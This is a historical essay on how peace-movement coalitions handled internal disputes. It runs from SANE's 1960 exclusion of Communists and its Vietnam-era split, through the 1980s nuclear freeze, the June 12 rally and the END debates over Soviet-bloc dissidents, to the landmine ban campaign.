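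SANE had individual members, so it was not strictly an issue coalition, but it had many of the same problems. The sociologist Nathan Glazer, who was active in a smaller peace group, described it as a coalition of pacifists and supporters of world government. Pickett came from the pacifists and Cousins from the world federalists. Glazer (1961) explained in *The Peace Movement in America* that nuclear testing brought them together with many other people because fallout threatened health and food. SANE's campaign on fallout was specific and effective, but its leaders struggled to turn the larger problem of preventing nuclear war into simple demands.

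The testing moratorium of 1958 came with treaty talks. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, according to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). On 19 May 1960 SANE held a rally at Madison Square Garden in New York. The left-wing weekly National Guardian (1960) reported that nearly 20,000 people attended. The speakers included Alfred Landon, a former Republican governor of Kansas, the socialist Norman Thomas and the union leader Walter Reuther.

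### Senator Dodd's charge

Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, sat on the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence. Six days before the rally, the subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams, one of the rally's organisers in New York. Immediately after the rally, Dodd accused SANE of letting Communists infiltrate it.

The rally and the start of the investigation both date from 1960, not 1961 as Falzone (2012) states in *Communism and Anticommunism*. The programme that SANE (1960) printed for the rally gives the date as 19 May 1960. A catalogue entry for the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Communist infiltration in nuclear test ban movement* (1960) dates Abrams's testimony to 13 May 1960, and the inventory of the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *SANE, Inc. Records* lists SANE's legal papers on the Dodd subcommittee under the same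 year.

Dodd's charge had some basis. According to Scott, SANE's own leaders found that some members had communist affiliations. Glazer thought few members were acting on party orders. A larger group, especially in New York, were former Communists and others who regarded the Soviet Union or Cuba as superior societies that deserved their loyalty. Most of them could sincerely support a test ban, so the dispute was over whether an American campaign could include people with those loyalties during the Cold War, not over SANE's core demand.

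SANE publicly objected to a congressional committee's intrusion, saying that it had always followed its declared principles and could guard them itself. SANE's national committee then set out to remove Communists and their sympathisers. Its new charter for local groups stated that people "will not be welcome as members" if party discipline or political allegiance prevented them from judging totalitarian nations by the same standards as others. Cousins later described the rule as a ban on Communists and anyone else not free to criticise other countries as they did the United States.

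The exclusion rule mattered most in New York. Elsewhere the national office chartered each local group directly, but the more than fifty groups in New York held charters from the Greater New York Committee. In November 1960 the national committee ended those charters and began setting up new neighbourhood committees. Groups that wanted to continue had to apply to the national office and accept the rule. Glazer reported in April 1961 that about twenty-five had refused or were going to refuse, and that some had formed the Greater New York Conference of Peace Groups.

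Three people resigned from the national boards and sponsoring committees, including the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee. Gilmore's departure was especially damaging because he chaired the Greater New York Committee and sat on the national board, so he was one of the few people who could mediate between them.

### The arguments over the exclusion rule

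Falzone writes that Cousins and the board wanted the American establishment to take them seriously, and preferred reorganising the New York chapters to risking the whole organisation's reputation. This suited their strategy, which depended on persuading officials and senators who already had some sympathy with a test ban. The government was already negotiating one, and SANE's supporters stressed that its programme agreed with official disarmament policy. A reputation for communist influence would have given those officials and senators an easy reason to stay away.

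Glazer also gave a reason unrelated to Dodd. He argued that in some chapters the sympathisers set a tone that drove off anti-Communists who might have worked for disarmament. A membership rule open to everyone can still exclude people in practice in this way. But Glazer also blamed SANE's vague statements about world law for making it easy for the sympathisers to join.

Opponents in New York called the charter a loyalty test and a witch-hunt. A. J. Muste, the best-known American pacifist and a sponsor of the Greater New York Committee, was particularly bitter that some SANE leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. He also opposed a united front with Communists, but thought SANE could keep them out by stating its position plainly and working for it. On this view, SANE conceded Dodd's accusation by carrying out the purge, just after its board had denied his right to interfere.

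The purge did not stop the attacks. In March 1961 Senator James Eastland, a Mississippi Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, renewed the charge of infiltration, relying on secret testimony from 24 witnesses. Nine of them were chairmen of local New York groups who had refused to answer questions about communism. SANE's political director replied that the organisation had dealt with the problem the previous November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. According to the National Guardian (1961), the subcommittee also kept pursuing Pauling, who had already left. If the board hoped the rule would satisfy the subcommittee, the critics were right. But the board also cared about officials, journalists and donors, and the rule gave it something to tell them.

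The number of members SANE lost is harder to establish. Scott writes that membership "declined drastically" after the investigation. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, writes that the 1963 treaty then sped up the decline by calming public fear of fallout. Neither gives a figure for the early 1960s. The Harvard Crimson (1967) put membership at 23,000 in April 1967, only slightly below the 1958 figure. If both counts are right, either the losses were smaller than Scott suggests or SANE had regained most of the lost members by then. The loss of organisers is clearer. About half the New York groups left, SANE lost support among radical pacifists, and many frustrated members moved to more radical groups such as the Student Peace Union.

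### Did the rule protect the test ban?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 met most of SANE's core demand, although underground tests remained legal. According to Peace Action, SANE's successor organisation, President Kennedy sent Cousins to talk to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Paradowski writes that Cousins helped break deadlocks in the negotiations. SANE then campaigned for the Senate to ratify the treaty.

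Cousins's role as Kennedy's go-between is the best evidence that the leaders' strategy worked. Kennedy would have taken a greater political risk in using Cousins if Cousins had defended the New York chapters against a Senate committee. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, SANE could also condemn it without an internal dispute. That November, SANE prepared an advertisement calling the Soviet tests a crime, while Gensuikyo was still arguing over how to respond.

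But the exclusion rule was probably not essential to either. The national board already included prominent anti-Communists such as Thomas, and would almost certainly have condemned the Soviet tests anyway. Cousins was a well-known editor with his own contacts. The moratorium and the 77% support for it came before the rule, and Boyer notes that public opinion on testing also depended on relations with the Soviet Union.

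Women Strike for Peace also campaigned for the test ban but refused to purge itself. It began in autumn 1961, when some 50,000 women in more than sixty communities protested the Soviet Union's return to atmospheric testing and American plans to follow (Bush, 2017, *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace*). It had no official hierarchy.

The House Un-American Activities Committee held hearings on communist infiltration of peace groups from 11 to 13 December 1962 and called several of the women to testify. Supporters packed the room and handed out bouquets. According to a 2016 post on the blog Chance democratic, which reviews a history of the group, a congressman asked one witness whether she had worn a coloured paper daisy to show she was a member. She replied that the question amused her because it sounded so far from communism, but she still invoked her constitutional right not to answer.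 One newspaper column was headlined "Peace Gals Make Red Hunters Look Silly".

The women's refusal did not prevent the treaty, and Bush credits them with helping to bring it about. This weakens the claim that a test-ban campaign had to exclude Communists to succeed. But their situation was easier than SANE's. They faced Congress two and a half years later, and the committee looked foolish when it treated middle-class mothers as subversives. They also did not depend on private access to the White House. SANE may have won that access partly through its caution, while Women Strike for Peace applied public pressure that a more cautious organisation could not have matched.

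Defiance still carried legal risks. Women Strike for Peace founder Dagmar Wilson and her colleague Donna Allen later faced charges of contempt of Congress for refusing to testify at a closed hearing. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *HUAC Opposition* describes a January 1965 press photograph of them with a third defendant, taken after Wilson had pleaded innocent.

### Vietnam and the limits on slogans

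Once SANE had won the treaty, it needed a new cause. Paradowski writes that it chose the Vietnam War as an issue that might bring back members and money. Its leaders also had convictions about the war. SANE was distributing literature on Vietnam in 1964 and placed its first newspaper advertisement on the subject in February 1965. It organised a march on Washington on 27 November 1965, which Peace Action describes as the largest antiwar demonstration up to that time.

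SANE's organisers, who wanted a negotiated settlement, limited the slogans for the march and avoided "immediate withdrawal". Links' *Ultraleftism has never ended a war*, an article by left-wing critics of this approach, explains that liberal groups thought politicians who accepted the basic premises of the Cold War would stop listening to them if they demanded withdrawal. Like the 1960 charter clause, the limit on slogans kept SANE acceptable to people in government.

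The same article argues that the approach failed. While SANE cultivated sympathetic Democrats, President Lyndon Johnson sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Vietnam and intensified the bombing of the North. The Democrats whom the liberals had courted either supported the president or could not change the policy. Access to politicians had helped SANE when it sought a treaty that the government already wanted, but the war was the government's own policy. SANE's defenders can reply that it kept trying to work through the political system. It was the first nonpartisan group to support Senator Eugene McCarthy's peace candidacy for president, and Peace Action credits that decision with beginning the process that drove Johnson from office in 1968. Peace Action, as SANE's successor, has reason to give it generous credit, but the claim that moderation achieved nothing also goes too far.

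### The Spring Mobilization of 1967

Unlike SANE, the broadest antiwar coalition of the time did not restrict membership by political affiliation. The Spring Mobilization Committee (1967) planned marches in New York and San Francisco for 15 April and declared that it allowed no exclusion "on political, racial or religious grounds". Organisations could decide how far to take part and issue their own calls. The founding chairman, Muste, had criticised SANE's exclusion rule, and he died before the marches. Pauling was a sponsor. SANE now had to decide whether to join a coalition that some of the people it had alienated in 1960 were helping to lead or support.

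SANE declined, officially because the Mobilization's policy and scope did not fit its own. *The Harvard Crimson* reported that some members thought the Mobilization put almost all the blame for the war on Washington. That objection was consistent with the principle behind Cousins's rule, that members should judge every country by the same standard. Donald Keys, SANE's executive director, expected many members to march as individuals.

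Benjamin Spock, the paediatrician famous for his book on child care, disagreed with that decision. SANE had featured him in an April 1962 advertisement headed "Dr. Spock is worried", and by 1967 he was its co-chairman. He was also a leader of the Mobilization, and on 15 April he walked at the front of the New York march with Martin Luther King.

SANE had in effect adopted the loosest arrangement a coalition can have, letting members speak for themselves. This works when the public can tell members' views from the organisation's, but few people could do so with Spock, SANE's best-known spokesman.

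Penilla's *The Spring Mobilization Committee to End the War in Vietnam, 1967* estimates that the Mobilization drew more than 500,000 people in the two cities. *The Harvard Crimson* called the planning meetings "dogfights" but reported that no group had defected by the day of the march. David Dellinger, the Mobilization's chief organiser in New York, told reporters that the speakers were giving personal views because there was no official line. That approach was enough to hold a coalition together for a one-day event, but a lasting organisation such as SANE needed a common policy, and its board had to defend whatever its chairmen did.

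The openness also drew the publicity that SANE's leaders had feared. At the press conference the day before the march, reporters asked mostly about communist control, violence and Viet Cong flags. The New York *Daily News* illustrated its front-page story with a picture of a Communist Party official. About 100 party members marched in New York, a tiny part of the crowd.

The dispute split SANE that autumn. Time's *Protest* reported that a group of dissenters had drafted a letter of resignation. They described a deep divide between members who wanted to change policy democratically and members who thought society had to be overturned first. They found it "intolerable" that Spock was both a SANE spokesman and co-chairman of the National Conference for New Politics, which had called Israel imperialist and supported "wars of national liberation". By then members were arguing about more than Vietnam.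 Every officer of SANE's Northern California region resigned over the same basic issue.

Cousins and Keys also resigned in 1967, and Scott writes that membership and influence then fell steeply. Spock's supporters could reasonably have thought these losses were worth accepting, because in their view a peace organisation that would not join the largest protest against a war in progress had put its reputation above its purpose. The Mobilization also linked the war to the bomb in its call to march, warning that nuclear holocaust remained the ultimate danger as the fighting went on. If that was right, Vietnam was part of SANE's subject. But neither argument required SANE to share a chairman with the National Conference for New Politics, and the dissenters had a stronger case on that point.

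### What happened to the work on nuclear weapons

The list of SANE's national advertisements in the Swarthmore archive roughly shows its priorities. Those from 1957 to 1963 are mostly about testing and disarmament, and one from July 1965 is still about a third world war. The next four, from spring 1966 to December 1968, have headlines about peace, the president's credibility, negotiations on Vietnam and the election, and none mentions nuclear weapons.

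Boyer shows that public interest in the nuclear issue had collapsed before Johnson's main escalation in Vietnam, so the war alone does not explain the campaign's decline. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell off sharply after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had taken in many of SANE's disaffected members, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 delegates came to its convention.

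Boyer attributes much of this to the treaty itself and to the easing of the Cold War. Tests had moved underground, where they no longer contaminated milk or made news, and people took the treaty as a sign that the danger was receding. But the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, although the moratorium had covered nearly three of those earlier years. SANE had won support by campaigning on fallout, so once the treaty addressed that issue, many supporters no longer had the reason they had joined for.

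Women Strike for Peace also shifted from nuclear testing to Vietnam by the mid-1960s, according to Swarthmore College's *Women Strike for Peace, 1961-1975*, seemingly with less internal trouble. Wilson was a vice-chairman of the Spring Mobilization, and many members marched. When asked about civil disobedience, she said they had not turned to it but might. The group had no chapters to discipline and little formal structure, so it had fewer decisions to fight over. But its unity did not keep it working on nuclear weapons, just as SANE's exclusion rule had not kept SANE working on them.

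In 1969 SANE returned to the issue of nuclear weapons with a campaign against the antiballistic missiles that the government proposed to build to shoot down incoming warheads. Its March advertisement attacked the plan under the heading "From the people who brought you Vietnam...". The war that had divided SANE had also made the public more distrustful of the Pentagon, and the advertisement tried to use that distrust against the missile system. The Senate narrowly approved the system that August. SANE remained weak through the 1970s and recovered only with the nuclear protests of the early 1980s. It merged with the freeze campaign in 1987.

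## Nuclear protest in the 1980s, Lebanon and the Soviet bloc

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, dropped one of her two original demands when she started the next mass campaign against nuclear weapons. In mid-1979 she suggested that the scattered peace groups unite behind a freeze on the nuclear arms race and an end to military intervention abroad. By December, when she addressed the annual meeting of the antinuclear organisation Mobilization for Survival, she spoke only of the freeze, according to Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

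Under her proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would favour neither side, and reductions could follow.

Forsberg explained her reasoning in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). Peace groups were asking for everything from the cancellation of a single weapon to total disarmament, and she thought the mixture confused people. In her view, neither small nor utopian demands motivated them, and demands on the United States alone put them off. She wanted a moderate demand that would bind the Soviet Union as well as the United States. An excerpt published by Macmillan traces this outlook to her first job in the field, as a typist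 at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five.

Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, cites 1984 polls that show why the bilateral form mattered. About 85% of Americans thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy, and 82% opposed disarming unilaterally, yet over 80% wanted both superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons. People who feared Moscow and people who blamed Washington could both support the freeze, because it would stop Soviet and American missiles alike, and they didn't have to say who was responsible for the Cold War. Gensuikyo had tried to add opposition to tests "by any nation" by majority vote eight years after its founding. The freeze campaign's core demand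 applied to both superpowers from the start, so nobody joined under a different understanding.

Forsberg's institute, the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. That November the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, and Forsberg recalled that some places backed both the freeze and Ronald Reagan. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, turning down offers from peace groups on the East Coast. Its eventual endorsers included the Roman Catholic Church, the Synagogue Council of America, 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO, a union federation that had been rather hawkish during the Cold War.

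Reagan said in late 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet direction. Public support for a freeze averaged 72% in five polls taken in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. SANE had faced a similar charge in 1960 and responded with a purge. The freeze campaign was less vulnerable to the charge, partly because the political climate was calmer and partly because its demand plainly applied to the Soviet Union too.

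### The June 12 Rally Committee

Forsberg had left out intervention, but many of the people she wanted to unite still cared about it. They raised it again in the coalition that planned a demonstration in New York for 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament. The June 12 Rally Committee was an event coalition, although it worked for 18 months. According to *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters*, an organiser's recollection in The Nation, some 600 groups spread the word and arranged transport.

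The coalition had no rule like SANE's against Communists. Myerson (2022), in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York's Central Park*, recalls being one of the organisers while heading the US Peace Council, a post he took at the Communist Party's request. The serious quarrels were over whether to address American military intervention more directly, how to bring more people of colour into the leadership, and whether to run the coalition from the top down. By 20 April the dispute had reached the press, under the headline "War in Peace: The Fight for Position in New York's June 12 Disarmament Rally" (clipping held by the UCLA Asian American Studies Center).

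HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, which draws on a book by the historian Vincent Intondi, describes how Black, Asian American and Hispanic groups challenged the committee by forming the Third World and Progressive People's Coalition, led largely by the National Black United Front. They called for unilateral nuclear disarmament, an end to American military aggression in Central America, and an end to racism at home. *Review of Intondi's, Saving the World from Nuclear War* (Ross, 2025) reports that they would take part only if they had genuine representation in the leadership, and that they wanted the rally to denounce American intervention "from Central America to Southern Lebanon".

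HuffPost claims that the committee, made up mostly of traditional peace groups, did not want minority participation. John Collins of Clergy and Laity Concerned, a founding member, gave a milder explanation, saying that the peace movement was white, middle class and "to a certain degree racist", in the sense that many of its members did not know how to work with Third World groups. HuffPost also says that David McReynolds of the War Resisters League criticised the movement for letting African American groups march, but it quotes him saying only that "for better or worse" the focus was not on civil rights or the treatment of poor Americans, which is an argument for a narrow demand.

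The Reverend Herbert Daughtry, leader of the Black United Front, met the committee, and the two sides reached a settlement. By the day of the rally, at least half of its leaders were Black. NTI's *Dr. Vincent Intondi on Lessons from the 1982 Disarmament Rally* reports Intondi's view that the quarrel almost prevented the rally and that those who wanted to link disarmament with other struggles won. They won on leadership but only partly on the demands. Sinclair (2023), in *Vincent J Intondi, Saving the World from Nuclear War*, lists the condemnation of superpower intervention in the official slogans as one of the main sticking points. The event's official title, as Pacifica Radio Archives records it, called for freezing and reducing nuclear arms and moving military money to "Human Needs", but did not mention intervention or racism.

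The rally's title worked as a compromise because it did not limit what anyone could carry or say. Nine days beforehand, a student newspaper, the Daily Tar Heel (1982), reported that the rally would press Reagan to stop intervening in the third world. The Arms Control Association's *The Fight Continues* says that many who attended linked nuclear weapons to poverty in Black communities or to American policy in El Salvador. Police estimated the crowd in Central Park at more than 750,000 by mid-afternoon, and most accounts put the total at about a million.

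Two days later, the War Resisters League coordinated sit-ins at the UN missions of all five major nuclear powers, and police arrested nearly 2,000 people. Groups that wanted civil disobedience could organise it after the rally without committing the churches and unions that had marched with them.

### Chomsky's case against a narrow movement

Israel had invaded Lebanon on 6 June, six days before the rally. Writing for the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP) that September, Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, compared the huge crowd in New York with the few thousand people around the country who had protested against the invasion and American support for it. He thought the smaller protests were arguably the more direct response to the danger of nuclear war.

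Chomsky considered efforts to reverse the arms race imperative but secondary, because even sharply reduced arsenals could still devastate the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that any direct fighting between the two would probably escalate to nuclear war, so the best way to prevent one was to settle or limit the conflicts that might draw them in. He saw little chance of such a conflict in Europe and a much greater chance in the Third World, above all in the Middle East.

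He then described how Lebanon could lead there. Israel might attack Syria itself, the Soviet Union might move to support its Syrian ally, and even a hint of Soviet action would bring in the United States in force. Washington had put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1973, when it appeared that Moscow might act to enforce a ceasefire in Egypt. Or the war could spread to Syria and push Iran towards Moscow, which the United States would not tolerate. Israel also had nuclear weapons.

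Chomsky thought that American campaigners should concentrate on conflicts that their own government could influence. They could only deplore some others, but Israel had planned its invasion of Lebanon assuming that the United States would support it politically and, if necessary, militarily. A disarmament movement that disregarded this, he wrote, "dooms itself to near irrelevance".

He also believed that the press treated the campaign kindly because a wish to avoid being blown up did not threaten people in power, as sympathy for the victims of American policy did. He thought a narrow focus on strategic weapons reinforced the idea that all world affairs were subordinate to the superpower contest. In his view, each superpower used the threat of the other to justify aggression in its own sphere, and strategic weapons gave both cover for it. Much of the world's population faced starvation, state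 terror or military attack and could regard fear of nuclear war as a luxury. He warned that the movement might fade as quickly as it had arisen unless it took up these harder questions.

Chomsky was in effect denying that Lebanon was an outside conflict. If regional wars are the most likely route to nuclear war, a campaign to prevent nuclear war has to oppose them. Some groups further left rejected the freeze itself. *The Militant*, the paper of the Socialist Workers Party, called it a "smokescreen" that hid the source of the danger. Byron Ackerman, a party member, objected in *Counterreports, Comments and Summary on Bilateral Nuclear Freeze Referendum* (Ackerman, Lovell and colleagues, 1982) that socialists would do better to accept the freeze and then explain their whole programme to the people it attracted.

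### The case for one demand

The risk of nuclear war is the chance that the superpowers fight multiplied by the chance that the fighting then turns nuclear. If these chances were, say, 10% and 50%, the risk would be 5%, and halving either would cut it to 2.5%. Chomsky assumed that the chance of fighting turning nuclear would stay high whatever the size of the arsenals. Forsberg worried about the kind of weapons as well as their number. She regarded the planned MX missile as a weapon for fighting a nuclear war, with no role in retaliating after an attack. Such weapons could give a government a reason to fire first in a crisis. If she was right, stopping them would reduce the danger in the Middle East too.

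Israeli and Syrian forces did fight in Lebanon that June, and the superpowers stayed out. This shows that the escalation Chomsky described was far from automatic, though one case does not show that the risk was small.

The coalition would probably have lost members if it had widened its platform. In August 1983 a march in Washington commemorated the 1963 civil rights march. Its official call included one sentence against "massive US arms exports" to areas "such as the Middle East and Central America". The call did not name Israel, but MERIP reported that the American Jewish Committee, the Anti-Defamation League and most other major Jewish organisations refused to endorse the march. They also pressed the organisers privately, and the Middle East section of the march's foreign policy paper became shorter and vaguer with each draft. The Synagogue Council of America had endorsed the freeze campaign,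 which probably could not have condemned the invasion of Lebanon and kept all its religious support.

Organisations were probably a bigger obstacle than the general public. MERIP cited polls in which most Americans opposed the invasion of Lebanon, and it doubted that the wording of the 1983 call would affect turnout much. But churches, synagogues and unions gave the freeze campaign legitimacy and local meetings, so their leaders' objections mattered.

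Even the demand to move money to social needs, which the New York rally had adopted, was dropped from a California ballot measure. According to *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, the measure originally called for both a freeze and spending weapons money on human needs. When polls predicted defeat, the organisers cut the second part, and the measure passed. Kemper adds that Harold Willens, a millionaire Democrat who had brought in money and publicity, pushed to remove the links to other issues, which caused unrest among grassroots campaigners. Unlike people at a rally, who can march behind several demands at once, voters who dislike one part of a ballot measure have to reject all of it.

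The narrow demand had a weakness that Chomsky did not mention. Almost anyone could endorse it, so politicians could do so with little risk. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution with 278 votes, after amendments had made it only advisory. Within weeks it approved $625 million for the MX missile. Forsberg said that the second vote "just tore up the freeze movement", because it showed that support for the resolution was lip service.

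### The committee on Lebanon

Many of the peace organisations that had endorsed the New York rally did act on Lebanon, but under another name. MERIP reported in its summer 1982 issue that they had jointly demanded an immediate Israeli withdrawal and a halt to American arms sales across the region, including to Israel. A new National Emergency Committee on Lebanon would coordinate activities and share information. MERIP does not say exactly who founded the committee, but the rally's endorsers seem to have been the main groups behind the demand.

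This is close to a pure example of the separate committee. The groups that cared most about Lebanon could start work within weeks, without the consent of a coalition that had nearly broken up over the wording of its slogans. Endorsers of the rally who disagreed or had no view could stay out. On 18 June the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, addressed the UN disarmament session. About 5,000 people demonstrated against him, while JTA's *2500 rally in support of israel* reported a counter-rally sponsored by major Jewish organisations. Supporters of the disarmament rally could disagree that day without involving the freeze campaign.

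The arrangement was also easier for the June 12 coalition than it would have been for a lasting organisation, because the coalition had already held its event and had no future meetings for the dispute to disrupt. If Israel had invaded in March, the question of whether to mention Lebanon from the platform would have come up during the quarrel over intervention. A separate committee protects a coalition's unity, but it cannot bring in members who would rather not be involved. The 5,000 people who protested against Begin were a tiny fraction of the crowd six days earlier, and Chomsky complained that the large movement stayed away from the more dangerous problem.

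### Fifty-one disputes in Texas

The quarrels in New York were unusually visible, but local groups often had similar ones. In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), the sociologist Robert Benford counted 51 frame disputes in the movement in Austin, Texas. A frame dispute is a quarrel between allied groups over how to define the problem, the remedy or the public message.

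Benford sorted the disputes into three types. Diagnostic disputes were about what the problem was and who had caused it. *The Role of Ideas* describes one in which some Austin groups wanted to focus on underlying causes such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on particular policies and politicians. Prognostic disputes were about the remedy, as when the groups in New York disagreed about a bilateral freeze and unilateral disarmament. Frame resonance disputes were about how to present the message to win people over. The decision to cut "human needs" from the California measure is an example, since campaigners could have made it without changing their minds about military spending.

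The type of dispute affects what a compromise can achieve. Two groups that differ only over presentation can compromise by using different leaflets for different audiences. Chomsky disagreed with the freeze campaign about the source of the nuclear danger, so better wording could not have settled the dispute.

Benford found that the disputes discouraged some participants and energised others, and that they divided the movement while drawing members of the same faction closer together. Similarly, in 1982 the fight over leadership nearly wrecked the rally but also brought in organisations that had felt shut out. Benford studied a single city, however, and the groups in Austin mostly did not have to share a budget or an official position. Disputes would probably do more damage in a national coalition with a single spokesman.

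### European Nuclear Disarmament and the Soviet bloc

European campaigners had a more immediate target in the 572 new American missiles that NATO had decided in December 1979 to place in Western Europe. Kemper notes that some campaigners criticised the American freeze for giving these missiles low priority. European campaigners also had to decide whom to talk to on the other side of the Iron Curtain.

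European Nuclear Disarmament (END) began with an appeal in April 1980, which the British historian E. P. Thompson helped to write. The appeal called for a Europe free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal". Like Forsberg, its drafters blamed neither superpower alone, but they went further than she did by defending the right of citizens in both East and West to take part in a common movement. This made the freedom of East European campaigners part of END's core demand, at least on paper.

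Soviet-bloc governments had their own peace committees, which welcomed protests against NATO's missiles and defended Soviet policy. Independent activists lacked official protection. In June 1982, a small group formed in Moscow to build trust between the superpowers, and the authorities soon confined its founder, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. In Czechoslovakia, members of the human rights group Charter 77 risked prison.

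Thompson and his allies argued that a Western movement that ignored these people would help one of the two blocs it opposed. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and a founder of Charter 77, explained in *Anatomy of a Reticence* (1985) why dissidents were wary of Western peace campaigners. He wrote that official propaganda had made the word "peace" meaningless to people in his country, and he did not believe that a state that persecuted its own citizens could be relied on to keep peace abroad.

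Those who favoured contact with the official committees did so partly because only governments could remove missiles, and the committees were a route to those governments. Tying disarmament to human rights might delay it until the Soviet system changed, which few people in 1982 expected to happen soon. Western governments also used Soviet repression to justify the new missiles. In several Western countries, Communists were among the most active organisers of the protests, so a break with the official committees could also split the movement at home.

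END's annual conventions, which began in Brussels in 1982, had to decide which Eastern groups to invite. Groups that backed the appeal ran the conventions, so the official committees could not help organise them but could attend as guests. The committees did not always want to attend. In December 1982 Yuri Zhukov, the head of the Soviet Peace Committee, wrote to Western peace groups accusing the organisers of the next convention, in West Berlin, of trying to split the movement. In 1984 the organisers of the Perugia convention invited both the official committees and independent activists. The official delegates came, but Eastern governments refused to let most of the independent activists travel, and Western participants protested in the hall on their behalf. Charter 77 had to address the 1985 convention in Amsterdam by letter.

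Inviting everyone let Eastern governments choose who attended, though it looked even-handed. END did not break up over the issue. Some of its members worked on a separate network for dialogue with independent groups in the East, much as the American groups had done over Lebanon. Each side could later claim to have been partly right, because the 1987 treaty that removed the missiles came out of talks between governments, and two years later the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, the official committees lost their sponsors, and Havel became president of Czechoslovakia.

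### The merger with SANE

By then the American freeze campaign no longer existed as a separate organisation. It had spent its money and volunteers on the 1984 election, supporting the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale. The Democrats endorsed a freeze while also backing new missiles, and Reagan won easily. Reagan had also begun to talk about arms control and had proposed a missile defence, which calmed some of the fear behind the campaign. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons grow around simple demands and usually decline when governments seem to be dealing with the problem, because those demands then lose urgency.

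Chomsky was right that the movement would fade quickly, but Reagan's response and the lost election explain its decline better than its silence on the Middle East. Wittner gives the campaign much of the credit for Reagan's turn to negotiation, while Kemper thinks its influence was more indirect, but "near irrelevance" was too harsh on either account.

The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and the joint organisation became Peace Action in 1993. The merger gave freeze supporters an established national body as many of them were moving on to wider subjects. Forsberg said in 1987 that local groups were discussing military spending, conventional forces in Europe and relations with the Soviet Union, and asking why the freeze had not ended the arms race. Her institute's directory listed 5,000 local peace groups in 1986, up from a few hundred in the late 1970s.

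*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* reports that surveys of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 found a shift away from bilateral frames such as the freeze. By 1994 a lobbyist for the Union of Concerned Scientists was describing work on peacekeeping and "multilateral responses to regional conflicts", which was closer to what Chomsky had asked for. Kemper writes that public support had fallen substantially by then, above all for arms control and freeze groups. The movement was much smaller when it took up regional wars than when Chomsky had urged it to.

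## The landmine campaign and its successors, 1992–2026

While American peace groups were turning from nuclear weapons to regional wars, aid workers in those wars were dealing with antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and can do so decades after the fighting ends. Jody Williams (1999) recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that the end of the Cold War had let people think about problems of war other than how to avoid a nuclear one. Groups working on refugees, child welfare, development and human rights all found that mines were disrupting their programmes, and concluded that the problem would last until governments gave up the weapon.

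Williams coordinated the campaign that followed. Bobby Muller, who ran the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, and Thomas Gebauer of the German relief organisation Medico International agreed in late 1991 to start a worldwide movement. In October 1992 their organisations and four others formally launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The other four were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights. According to *Walking Together or Divided Agenda* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001), three of the six specialised in physical rehabilitation, one in clearing mines, and two in human rights or medical support. None of the six was mainly an antiwar organisation.

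### One demand and few rules

The campaign wanted a ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and more money for clearing mines and helping the people they had injured. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a short history from the time of the 1997 Nobel award, describes the ICBL as a flexible network of organisations with common objectives. Members had to share very little beyond those objectives. The ICBL had no central office, and each organisation or national campaign took on the work that suited its mandate and its country's politics. Williams thought this structure forced members to do the work themselves.

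The six founders formed a steering committee in 1993. As national campaigns multiplied, the ICBL enlarged the committee in 1996 and 1997, adding the Afghan, Cambodian, Kenyan and South African campaigns and Rädda Barnen, the Swedish branch of Save the Children. This gave mine-affected countries a say, although some groups from the global South reportedly still felt marginalised. In 1993, between 40 and 70 organisations attended the first international conference, in London. By March 1999 the ICBL counted more than 1,300 organisations in over 80 countries.

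Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, argues that campaigners won by turning a political issue into a humanitarian one. They put mine victims in front of the press and told governments that mines had little military value compared with the harm they did to civilians. Supporting the campaign did not require deciding which side in Angola or Cambodia had been right to fight.

The ICBL's common call did not mention the justice of any war, military alliances or defence spending, and the eventual ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines. Muller, a former Marine lieutenant who lobbied the Pentagon, could therefore work alongside peace groups and churches. Three weeks after the treaty took effect in March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Canada and Norway, which had been among the campaign's closest government partners, contributed aircraft. An antiwar coalition would have had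 to condemn them or explain why it had not, but the ICBL's members did not have to agree about the bombing.

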